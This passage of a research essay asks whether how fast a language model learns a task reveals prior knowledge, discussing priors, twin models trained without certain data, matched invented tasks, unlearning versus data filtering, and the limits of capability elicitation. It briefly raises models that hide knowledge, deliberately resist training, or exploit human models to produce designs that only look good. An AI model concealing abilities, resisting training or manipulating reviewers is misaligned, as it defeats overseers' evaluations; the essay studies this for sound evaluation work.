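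The veteran and the minimalist also improve at about the same pace. Any wrong list agrees with the right one on exactly half of all possible rows, so each random row removes, on average, half the remaining weight on wrong lists. After eight rows, both give the true list an average weight of at least 94%, while the newcomer still has about 4,000 lists to choose from.

So learning speed on a single task measures how much weight the learner gave the right rule in advance, but doesn't show where that weight came from. This is also true of real networks, though they are not exact Bayesian learners. If a network has an online code length of L bits, the network and its training procedure together gave the right labels a probability of 2^(−L) before training began. That probability could have come from experience of the task or from a general habit.

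The minimalist is also hard to tell from a model that knew the rule outright in practice, because they differ by only 4 bits and an estimate of excess description length can be off by hundreds of bits if the test set is small.

General habits can only help so much, though, because the weights have to add up to 1. At most 16 rules can have a weight of 1/16 each. Averaged over all possible lists, no learner can do better than the newcomer's 20 bits, so the minimalist must be slower on complicated lists if it is faster on short ones. A table of 10,000 unrelated birth years has no short description, so a preference for simple rules doesn't help a model learn it. The worry about strong learners therefore applies to tasks whose rules are simple or resemble rules the model has encountered elsewhere. Unfortunately, that probably includes much of what evaluators test.

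### Is a good prior already knowledge?

One could reply that the minimalist did know something. It had a 16-bit head start over the newcomer, the same as the veteran's, and a head start in bits looks like information about the task.

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the World Health Organization dated from a different year, and the same approach helps here. If the setter had favored 16 other lists, the veteran would have had different experiences and would now have different weights. The minimalist's weights would be the same, so they contain no information about what the setter chose. The minimalist learned quickly because the setter happened to choose something simple.

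The reply still has some merit. If a developer or long training gave a model its bias toward simple rules because simple rules are common, then the bias reflects a fact about the world. But that fact is about tasks in general, and knowing many such facts is a large part of what general learning ability means.

Philosophers have debated the same question about people since Plato's *Meno*, some 2,400 years ago. In it, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how long the sides of a square must be if it is to have twice the area of a square with two-foot sides. The boy wrongly answers four feet, then three. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square and asks a few more questions, and the boy agrees that a square built on the diagonal has the right area. Meno confirms that nobody taught the boy geometry, and Socrates concludes that the boy was recollecting what his soul knew before birth. His argument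 has nearly the same premises as the argument from fast learning, and the same weakness. Socrates provided most of the solution by choosing which line to draw, and the boy only had to count and compare areas to follow the rest.

John Locke objected in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that if being able to learn a truth makes it innate, then every truth anyone learns is innate. Leibniz answered by comparing the mind to a block of marble whose veins already outline Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to uncover the figure, but it is in the stone in a way that it isn't in a plain block. The veins resemble a prior because they favor one shape without displaying it. But they favor Hercules in particular, so Locke's objection is fair against anyone who claims that a figure is already in stone that is merely easy to carve.

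Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is more careful than the one in the *Meno* because it depends on what the examples leave undecided. English speakers turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had heard only simple questions might think the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, which would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children don't seem to make that mistake, and Chomsky held that they hardly ever hear the sentences that would correct it. He concluded that they are born with a principle specific to language, namely that grammatical rules operate on phrases and not on word order.

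In Bayesian terms, the first half of this argument is sound. If two rules fit the evidence equally well, the evidence leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, so any preference between them must come from the prior. But that preference need not be specific to language.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, tested an alternative by building an ideal learner that could choose between grammars with nested phrases and simpler kinds without them. Its prior favored shorter grammars, whether or not they had phrases. The data were sentences that adults had spoken to one American child, with each word replaced by its grammatical category. Given only the most common sentence patterns, the learner chose a grammar without phrases, because listing a few patterns takes little space. Given the full range of sentences, it chose a grammar with phrases,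 which could reuse the same few rules across many patterns. That grammar also accepted questions of the barking-dog type, although the data contained none.

So a general preference for short descriptions can explain some of what Chomsky attributed to innate knowledge of language. Parts of language may still be innate. Perfors and colleagues gave their learner the ability to represent phrase structure, and they point out that they are asking only whether it also needs a built-in bias toward using it. We do not yet know whether the minimalist or the veteran is the better model of a child, and measuring how fast children learn will not tell us.

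### Networks with a borrowed head start

Experimenters can give an artificial network a prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) defined a probability distribution over simple invented languages and drew thousands of languages from it. They trained a network to learn each one from a few strings of symbols, adjusting its starting parameters after every attempt so that it would learn the next language better. The network could then learn formal languages from a handful of examples about as well as an ideal Bayesian learner with the same prior. A standard network of the same design, without this training, needed far more examples.

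In a larger body of work, on "pre-pretraining", researchers train networks on meaningless symbols before any ordinary text. *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) uses symbols from a short program that produces nested brackets, sorted and reversed sequences, simple arithmetic and similar patterns. An automatic check rejects any program that outputs English words. The team pretrained small networks (690,000 parameters) on these symbols, then fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on English or Python. They tested a program written by hand and programs that Claude Sonnet 4 had revised over ten rounds to improve the results. The table converts the networks' scores into bits per character, where lower is better.

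| Test text | No symbols first | Hand-written program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles (WikiText-103) | 2.48 | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| Short stories (TinyStories) | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Python source code (CodeParrot) | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.68 |
| Python functions (CodeSearchNet) | 2.46 | 2.17 | 2.00 |

The results in the last column look best, but they are also the most open to contamination. Claude saw short samples of the target text while revising, and the search kept whichever program helped most with that text, so some information about the target could have leaked into the program. The revised programs also helped with datasets they had not been selected on, which makes this less of a concern. The hand-written program avoids the problem, and it produced a large gain on one dataset, small gains on two, and a loss on the fourth.

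The revised programs' lead over other symbol programs was largest after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, at 0.78 to 1.55 points of perplexity (2 raised to the loss in bits). By 20,000 steps it had shrunk to between 0.06 and 0.14. The choice of symbols therefore mostly affected the early part of the learning curve, which is where an evaluator looks for signs of prior knowledge.

Savings in examples can also make a small advantage look large. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model on nested brackets before English. It reached the same final loss on English as a model without this step, using a third fewer tokens. In the same line of experiments, *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports the benefit as a final loss only about 0.6% lower. The two figures are compatible because the learning curve is nearly flat by that stage, so even a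 tiny reduction in loss takes many more examples.

Researchers disagree about how useful the technique is. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports benefits for language, code and informal mathematics that persist after further fine-tuning. According to Gu and colleagues, such abstract data lets models reach the same loss with 55–86% of the original data. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) found that patterns from simulated grids of cells worked better as a first stage than ordinary web text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, by contrast, found that repeating ordinary text was more useful than any of the synthetic data tested, and cites a follow-up study in which the gain from brackets was inconsistent across model sizes and languages.

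Developers need to know whether training on symbols first beats training on extra text. Interpreting learning speed requires comparing symbols with no earlier training, because extra English before English is partly practice at the task itself. The evidence from that comparison favors a real but modest effect. It doesn't show that a general head start can match the one from knowing a task, and the gains from symbols so far are far smaller than that.

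### Larger models need fewer examples

General learning ability also grows with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that larger language models reach a given loss after seeing less text. A year later, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues asked in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* how much pretraining on English is worth to a model that is about to learn Python. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on some Python and worked out how much Python an untrained model of the same size would need to reach the same loss. The difference between the two amounts is the "effective data transferred", and it followed the formula

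D_T = *k* × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning set, N is the number of parameters and *k* is a constant. By this formula, a model ten times as large gets about 2.4 times as much out of the same pretraining. Ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by only about 1.5 times, so pretraining matters most, relative to the new examples, when those examples are scarce. Evaluators who test for latent knowledge work almost entirely in that range.

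These models were small by the standards of 2026, and the exponents describe only one pair of datasets, so they aren't a reliable basis for predicting how a current model will behave. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact exponents. If a large model masters a task in a tenth of the examples that a small one needs, the large model may have known more about the task, or it may just be larger.

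The formula doesn't show how much of the transferred data was knowledge of programming. English text from the web probably contains some code and a great deal of writing about code. More recent training methods mix the two sources of speed on purpose. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a coding model that trained on about 150 billion word fragments of code changes and simulated work sessions before its final fine-tuning. It then needed far fewer fine-tuning examples than the raw model to reach the same performance. The extra stage presumably taught the model many facts about software and made it better at learning from work sessions, but the number of examples saved doesn't separate the two effects.

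### Recognizing a task or learning it

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two ways that examples in a prompt might help a language model. The model may recognize a task it already knows or work out a new one.

Their tasks were ordinary classification problems, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. In one condition, they labeled the examples at random. The prompt still showed that the task was about sentiment and that the answers were "positive" and "negative", but not which reviews deserved which answer, so a model that succeeded must have recognized the task. In another condition, they sorted the examples correctly but replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant. Even small models could recognize tasks to some extent. Greater model size and more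 examples improved recognition only a little, but both helped models learn the symbols.

If this pattern holds more widely, success after a few examples is better evidence of familiarity in a small model than in a large one. However, the condition with symbols requires little learning, because a model that can already tell a good review from a bad one only has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of review. That is 1 bit of information when there are two symbols.

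Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained networks on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs linked by a hidden linear formula, and the network had to predict the output for a further input. Networks trained on a limited set of formulas picked the best match from that set and did badly on any other formula. Once the number of training formulas passed a threshold, the networks could solve new formulas nearly as well as the best statistical method for the problem. An experimenter who tested only a familiar formula would have seen both kinds of network succeed quickly.

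### Programming lessons for a model from 1930

Ideally, a tester would take a capable model that can't possibly know a subject and measure how fast it learns. Models trained only on text from before an early cutoff date come close to this ideal. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, when no digital computer existed. It also presents a "modern twin" with the same design, trained on web text with the same amount of computation. The two models perform similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so a large gap between them in programming should mostly reflect the difference in their training text.

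To test programming, the researchers put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and asked for a new one, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. They tested pairs of models of different sizes, each consisting of a model trained on old text and its twin. The models trained on old text did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. Their correct solutions were all either one-line programs or small changes to an example in the prompt.

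One of the successes was a version of clerks' code. The prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places forward, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. It copied the original and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. The relevant line has about 80 characters, so there are about 7,500 ways to replace a single character, and 100 random attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding the right change. Levine and colleagues say the result suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That seems right, but people knew that subtraction undoes addition long before 1931. The model combined old knowledge with a notation it had just seen, as the quick learner does.

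These results are evidence against the strongest version of the worry that a strong learner without the knowledge could learn just as fast. A model that was reasonably good at English and arithmetic did not pick up programming from a few examples, while an otherwise matching model that had been trained on code did much better. For a model of this size and a skill this broad, quick success would be good evidence of earlier exposure. Performance did improve slowly with size, so that conclusion may not extend to much larger models, some of which Levine and colleagues were planning to train.

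The comparison between the twins has two flaws. First, text from before 1931 exists only on paper, and errors in scanning it slow down learning. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Part of the gap between the twins could therefore be a difference in learning ability. Second, the date filter missed some later text. The 13-billion-parameter model has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations, so its training text could conceivably have mentioned computers too.

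Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions with TypewriterLM, the 7-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, catalog entries and web addresses from the scans. When they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, they allowed only answers whose words came from the historical source text, apart from a short list of function words, because answers written by a modern model would introduce modern ideas. They then measured how many bits the model needed to encode descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM needed more bits for events after 1913, whereas the figures for Llama 3.1 stayed comparatively flat. Researchers should run a check like this before claiming that a model is new to a subject. However, TypewriterLM is weaker than talkie, scoring 43% against 56% on a set of easy science questions, which makes it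 a poorer stand-in for a strong learner.

Fine-tuning gives a model much more to learn from than a few examples in a prompt. *talkie-1930-coder*, posted by ricdomolm on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes fine-tuning the 1930 model and a web-trained model on the same 100,000 records of software agents fixing bugs. Both were tested on 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which come from real Python projects. On average, the 1930 model solved 4.5% of them (about 20 problems) and the web-trained model solved 5.8% (about 26). With five test runs of one model and three of the other, this is weak evidence of any difference in performance.

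After that much training, having read about computers gave the web-trained model an advantage of at most a few bugs. Both scores are low, which may hide a larger difference on easier problems. They are also final scores. The web-trained model may well have been far ahead after the first thousand records, but only the two learning curves would show that.

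## Which comparisons can separate knowledge from learning ability?

Levine and colleagues gave talkie and its modern twin the same programming problems, changing the model but not the task. An evaluator can also keep the model and change the task, or change both. These designs rule out different explanations of fast learning other than prior knowledge.

### A second task for the same model

A matched control task is an invented task that is as hard as the real one and that the model can't already know about. To match clerks' code, the tester could make up a code that shifts letters seventeen places and keep it unpublished. The quick learner picks up both codes equally fast because it knows neither shift, while the informed model does better on clerks' code because it already knows that shift.

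The informed model also has to stop answering with a paragraph of history, but it must do this for both codes, so the bits this takes cancel when the tester subtracts one total from the other. Only the 4.6 bits for the size of the shift remain, which is too few to measure reliably in a real training run. A practical test therefore needs a task that involves much more knowledge.

If a model learns the real task faster than a matched control, its general learning speed can't explain the difference. But the real task might still be easier for any learner, just as real tags are easier to learn than Hewitt and Liang's random ones.

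In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) compared whole learning curves with those from control tasks. They tested versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture that trained on ten times as much data. In one task, the model chose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old. In another, it chose one of five words, from "never" to "always", to complete statements such as one about whether chickens have horns. They trained only the output layers, mostly on 62 to 4,000 examples, and repeated the training on a stripped-down version of each task. The stripped-down age task had only two numbers with a blank between them, and the answers became "ya" and "blah".

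| Task and model | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy after training | Average lead over the stripped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages: large RoBERTa | 98% | 100% | 51 points |
| Ages: large BERT, improved version | 70% | 100% | 15 points |
| Ages: baseline without a pretrained language model | 49% | 79% | 0 points |
| Frequency: large RoBERTa | 14% | 55% | 5 points |
| Frequency: baseline without a pretrained language model | 20% | 56% | 2 points |

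The average lead gives more weight to small training sets. RoBERTa and BERT both reached 100% on the age task, but BERT did nearly as well without the sentence, so it probably learned part of the task during fine-tuning. On the frequency task, RoBERTa did no better than a baseline that had only fixed word vectors, so its pretraining contributed little there.

The stripped version is not a close match, because the sentence also tells the model which comparison to make. A model that needed the sentence only to understand the task would also show a large lead. RoBERTa's 98% before any training is better evidence that it could already compare ages. *Life after BERT* (2022) explains that success without training leaves no doubt about where the knowledge came from, but that a model can fail such a test because of its wording, so researchers need both kinds of test.

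### How hard is an invented task?

An untrained network has no knowledge of either task, so training it on each can show whether one is harder. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. One version rearranges each sentence in an order that depends only on its length, so all sentences of ten word fragments get the same rearrangement. Anyone who knows the orders can undo them, so an ideal predictor would need as many bits for the scrambled text as for English. GPT-2 did much worse on the scrambled text than on English. Its results on reversed English, which also contains the same information, were much closer to its results on normal English.

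Kallini and colleagues think this happens because GPT-2 favors patterns among nearby words. If an evaluator used the scrambled text as a control for English, an untrained network would seem to have prior knowledge of English.

Smaller changes to a language allow a closer comparison, but their effects can be hard to measure. In another altered language, the marker for a singular or plural verb came four words after the verb instead of right after it. The models' overall scores hardly differed between the two versions, but Kallini and colleagues found a clear difference when they looked only at how well the models predicted the marker.

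The evidence is more encouraging for facts. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) paired real entities with invented ones of the same kind, such as a comb jelly from the Red Sea and a made-up relative from Aldabra Atoll. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on facts about both, using about the same amount of text per fact. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt. The models learned facts about real and invented entities about equally well.

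The type and number of facts mattered more. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000. A control for birth years should therefore also use years, and the same number of them. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy after training, so their results don't show that the models learned about real and invented entities at the same speed.

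There is some reason to think the speeds could differ. The model tested in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) gave invented entities an average 0.8% chance of being real, and their real matches 94.6%. After fine-tuning on single false facts, the gap shrank from 93.8 points to 62, mostly because the fine-tuned models gave invented entities a higher chance of being real. Some of the bits in an invented task may therefore come from raising the low probability the model initially gives to the entities being real.

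Well-known fiction makes a poor control. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates newly created statements from statements about published fiction, because many fictional entities have probably appeared in training data. A test of Dothraki vocabulary would partly measure how much a model had read about *Game of Thrones*. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) provide documents and questions about fictional events, and report that realistic ones are hard to build. Later models may train on any public dataset, so a careful evaluator would write new material.

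### The same task for a twin

A twin is a copy of the model trained without the relevant data. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), a study of systems that judge how engaged people are from video clips, sets a strict standard for twins. Its reference model has the same design, data preparation and training procedure as the original, and differs only in being trained from the start without certain people's clips. If the original learns a task much faster than such a twin, the ease of the task can't explain the difference.

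O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built twins of this kind for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents: every document with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The filtered models trained on a small amount of repeated data to match the amount of text used for the unfiltered model. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

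The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models that had been pretrained on the material and whose developers had then tried to suppress it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. So for a large body of facts, learning speed distinguished models with suppressed knowledge from models that had never had it. The filtered models could still answer questions when the information was in the prompt, which suggests that their general ability to use information in a text was intact.

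Ordinary biology papers can contain two of the listed terms, so the broad filter may have removed some of these papers from the twin's training data along with the dangerous material. Part of any gap could then come from the twin knowing less general biology.

Models can also raise their scores on multiple-choice tests by exploiting patterns in the answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used, so they removed questions that other models could guess. Even so, training filtered models on deliberately false biology documents often raised their scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this training made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. Comparing a model with its twin can't reveal this effect if only the exposed model has learned to use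 the patterns, but a test on invented biology with the same kinds of patterns could.

Models that never saw the data sometimes learn it surprisingly fast. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers trained without one of CIFAR-10's ten categories scored 0% on it at first and typically about 66% after an existing relearning attack. Classifiers that had seen the category and then unlearned it with a method called SCRUB typically rose from 1% to only about 24%. Without the classifiers that had never seen the category for comparison, that rise could have been mistaken for a sign of surviving knowledge.

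The result of the comparison can also depend on the dataset. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators that had unlearned a category. On handwritten digits, all of them recovered less of that category than a twin trained without it, but on photographs of faces, all of them recovered more. *UNO* doesn't report this comparison for ImageNet, a much larger dataset, because training a twin would have cost too much. Only the developer of a leading language model is likely to have both the data and the money to train its twin.

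The talkie models show that twins can differ in more than the intended way. The web-trained twin outscores talkie on knowledge tests. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, its lead shrank by about half. They attribute the remaining lead to poorly scanned text and a different mix of subjects.

### Subtracting twice

An evaluator can correct for differences in task difficulty and learning ability by training both models on both tasks. The figures in this example are illustrative and give the bits that each model uses above a fixed target loss while learning.

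| | Real task | Invented task | Difference between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 850 | 950 | 100 |
| Exposed model | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Saved by exposure | 450 | 50 | 400 |

With only the exposed model, the evaluator would find a gap of 500 bits between the tasks. But the twin, which knows nothing special about either task, also needs 100 bits more for the invented one. With only the real task, the evaluator would find that exposure saved 450 bits. But exposure also saved 50 bits on a task that nobody could have read about, which suggests that it made the model a slightly better learner. Both corrections give the same answer:

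specific saving = (850 − 400) − (950 − 900) = 400 bits

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that text. The study follows a small set of texts throughout training, so earlier versions of a model can stand in for a twin. It also found that memorization in small models predicts memorization in larger ones. If the same is true of savings in learning, small twins might be enough to estimate the savings in a large model, but this would need to be tested.

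The result combines four measurements, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each is typically off by 30 bits and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by 60 bits.

The calculation also assumes that the two tasks are about equally hard. A small difference, like the twin's 100 bits, does no harm if it is the same for both models, but a large one can mislead because better learners may save a percentage of the bits rather than a fixed number. For example, exposure might teach a model nothing about the real task but halve the bits it needs for any task. If the twin needs 1,000 bits for the real task and 400 for the invented one, the exposed model needs 500 and 200. The calculation would then give a specific saving of 300 bits, even though the model has no specific knowledge of the real task. This hardly matters in the main example, where exposure saved about 5% on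 the invented task. Assuming the same percentage for the real task changes the answer only from 400 to 405 bits.

Savings may also fail to add up because they overlap. A model that already knows an answer gains nothing more from being a good learner. If general ability therefore saved nothing on the real task, the evaluator shouldn't subtract the 50 bits, and the specific saving is the full 450 bits.

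The training algorithm has to be the same in all four runs. Suppose the evaluator halves the learning rate for the exposed model, which then needs twice as many bits, 800 for the real task and 1,800 for the invented one. The calculation now gives 900 bits, which is more than the twin needed to learn the real task from scratch.

Finally, exposure must not teach the model anything that helps with the invented task. If the manual of clerks' code also explains shift codes in general, a model that read it will learn the invented code faster too. The evaluator would then subtract that help as if it were general learning ability and underestimate what the manual taught. Related knowledge can also make the invented task harder to learn. A model that keeps giving the real answers to invented questions needs extra bits to learn the task, which makes the specific saving look too large.

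Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment compares models with and without a skill. The combined design would add an invented operation as a second task. For facts that don't imply one another, the held-out-facts test is simpler because the evaluator can calculate how well a guesser would do. The combined design is most useful for skills and for facts that follow patterns.

### A model that should know only metallurgy

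Some researchers would like to build AI systems that know a technical field but very little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the example of a system that designs a city's transit network. People will inspect the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system has no information about what people approve of, but with that information the system may have produced one that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, whose high score then reveals less about what they know. They also argue that a good model of human psychology would make it much easier for a system to manipulate people. They acknowledge that a system without one would be harder to use, because people would have to specify exactly what they wanted.

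Suppose a developer trains a language model only on metallurgy, and evaluators suspect that it has picked up information about people from acknowledgments, reviewers' letters and opinion pieces. The model does badly on direct questions about people, but this is weak evidence that it lacks the information, because it has never had to answer such questions.

For the real task, the evaluators show the model pairs of explanations of a laboratory result and train it to predict which one human reviewers preferred. The subject is familiar to the model, and the task is close to what worries Kumar and Garrabrant. For the matching invented task, the evaluators use the same pairs but replace the human reviewers with invented panels. Each panel weighs features of an explanation, such as how confident it sounds or whether it praises earlier work. The evaluators draw the weights at random and make the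 panels as consistent as the human reviewers. They use several panels because one might happen to resemble people. A panel with exactly opposite tastes would be just as bad, since a model that knew human tastes would only have to reverse its answers.

The twin trains on the same metallurgy text, but with the suspect passages replaced by other technical text. The developer also has to be careful with any later training. Levine and colleagues used modern AI models to help turn talkie into a conversation partner, and an earlier version answered in listicles after reinforcement learning. A chatbot that graded the metallurgy model's answers could pass on information about human tastes in the same way.

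The evaluators then compare how many bits exposure saved. These figures are also invented.

| Saved on human reviewers | Saved on invented panels | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | The suspect passages gave the model information about what people approve of. |
| 450 | 450 | They made it better at learning anyone's tastes, or the invented panels are too much like people. |
| 50 | 50 | They made it a slightly better learner, with no sign of added information about people. |
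| 50 | −350 | Something went wrong with the invented task or its training run. |

The top and bottom rows both give a specific saving of 400 bits. In the bottom row, the exposed model might have done badly because it expected human tastes, but then we would expect it to have saved more on the human reviewers. The evaluators should therefore publish all four totals.

Information that the model and its twin both have cancels out of the comparison. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. Metallurgy papers contain more, because researchers choose alloys that people want for bridges or surgical implants. To measure this information about people, the evaluators would need a twin whose training data depended less on human choices, such as simulated experiments on randomly generated alloys.

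Researchers could test for information about the model itself in a similar way. The real task would ask questions about how developers train and test language models, and the invented match would ask the same questions about a fictional kind of machine. The twin would train without any document that mentions language models. Zhao and colleagues found that facts about a persona a model was to adopt were not much easier for it to learn than facts about other things, so questions about the model itself may not need a special adjustment for difficulty. However, the twin has the same design as the original, so if a model could work out its number of layers from its own activations, both would have that advantage and the comparison would not reveal it.

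## Does slow learning show that the knowledge is absent?

If the metallurgy model needs as many examples as its twin to predict which explanations reviewers prefer, the evaluators may conclude that it has no extra information about people. That conclusion holds only if their training would have led the model to use such information if it had any. With a badly chosen training method, a model that already has the relevant knowledge can appear to lack it.

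### A bound in one direction

Suppose an evaluator trains a model on questions and answers that take 5,000 bits to encode, and the model then reaches a target score of 80%. The training script and the examples together form a program that does the task with the model's help, so they set a limit on the conditional task complexity:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ length of the script + length of the encoded examples

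No later experiment can raise this limit. If the model still scores 20%, the result sets no such limit. The evaluator has tried only one of the 2^5,000 possible 5,000-bit programs, and another of them, or a much shorter one, might work. In the 13-parameter experiments, for example, supervised fine-tuning brought out much less than reinforcement learning did.

Safety evaluators usually want to show that a model can't do better than some score, but a training run shows only that the model can do at least as well as it did in that run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attempts to retrain filtered models give only a lower bound on the worst possible behavior. Prompting has the same limitation. Greenblatt and colleagues note that showing a model lacks an ability is hard, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out.

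A failed attempt is still evidence if the method usually works on models that have the knowledge. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a model has hidden knowledge, and 90% of models without it learn slowly.

| Share of models with hidden knowledge that learn fast under this method | Probability of hidden knowledge after slow learning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
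| 70% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |

With the weakest method, slow learning barely changes the evaluator's estimate of whether the model has the knowledge. To find out which row applies, the evaluator has to test the method on models known to have hidden knowledge, and a few successes are not enough. If the method works on ten models out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, it would have to work on 59 out of 59.

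### How a model that knows the answer can learn slowly

A model may learn slowly because the learning rate is too low, as in the slower of Donoway and colleagues' two toy runs. Evaluators can reduce this risk by tuning the settings for each model separately. When Rathi and Radford (2026) retrained models on medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they gave each one the learning rate that let it catch up in the fewest steps. In some of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, retraining also worked slightly better when the learning rate started low and rose gradually.

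Greenblatt and colleagues found with their locked models that poor examples can hold a model back no matter how many it trains on. Good human examples can also hold it back. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that models may do better with strategies that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so an agent that learned to copy the humans might do worse.

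A model may also do badly because it has had little practice with the format of the test. O'Brien and colleagues considered whether their filter had removed too many multiple-choice questions along with the biology. They gave a filtered model and the unfiltered one extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, which they had also filtered. On the dangerous biology questions, the filtered model's score rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model's rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. The gap stayed at nearly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain it.

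Reinforcement learning can stall completely. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever the better attempts have in common. If every attempt fails, none is better than the others, so the model's parameters don't change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The task was far beyond that model, but the informed model from the clerks' code example would get stuck in the same way, because it would write a paragraph of history on every attempt. A reward that stays at zero also doesn't prove that success is impossible. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts per step, it has about a 37% chance of never succeeding in 156 steps.

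More sophisticated algorithms may not help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested several on a problem about finding paths through a network, including methods that reward partial progress or encourage varied attempts. None worked when the model never produced a correct answer. After the researchers added easier problems to the training set, the model eventually solved the hard ones with the original algorithm. An evaluator who had stopped after the first run without improvement would have underestimated what the model could learn. But the later success doesn't show that the model already knew the solution, because easier problems can teach a skill as well as bring out an existing one.

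A sufficiently capable model might also resist training on purpose, which an evaluator would have to rule out separately.

### Models that never had the knowledge

Despite these problems, models that lack a body of knowledge tend to learn it more slowly than models that have it but no longer show it. The best evidence comes from experiments that controlled each model's training data.

The largest example is O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which resisted retraining for far longer than models with suppressed knowledge. The researchers ran the 10,000-step retraining four times, twice adjusting all the parameters and twice using adapters. By their count, none of ten comparable studies had gone beyond 3,000 steps, and some had stopped after 20 or fewer.

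Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared data filtering with a method that confines knowledge to parameters developers can later delete. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each network for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only that part. The reserved part was switched off during training on articles clearly about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. They then retrained this model and several others on an even mix of biology and other articles, until each matched a model trained on everything at predicting biology text.

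The next table shows their results alongside Rathi and Radford's, which come from 1.8-billion-parameter models and concern medicine. In both studies, the researchers trained the unlearned model on all the text and then applied RMU.

| Study | How researchers kept the knowledge out | Retraining needed | Compared with the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Unlearning after training | 50 steps, 13 million tokens | 1 |
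| | Removing biology articles | 325 steps, 85 million tokens | 6.5 times |
| | Also removing medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 steps, 92 million tokens | 7 times |
| | Deleting the reserved parameters | 350 steps, 92 million tokens | 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Removing medical documents | | 1.5 times |
| | Showing medical words but not training the model to predict them | | 3 times |
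| | Hiding medical words | | 13 times |

Every method that kept the knowledge out during pretraining led to slower relearning than unlearning did, but the size of the difference varied widely. A model that had trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as one that had read them all and then unlearned them. No sensible cutoff on relearning speed would reliably separate those two, and an evaluator without both curves probably couldn't tell which was which.

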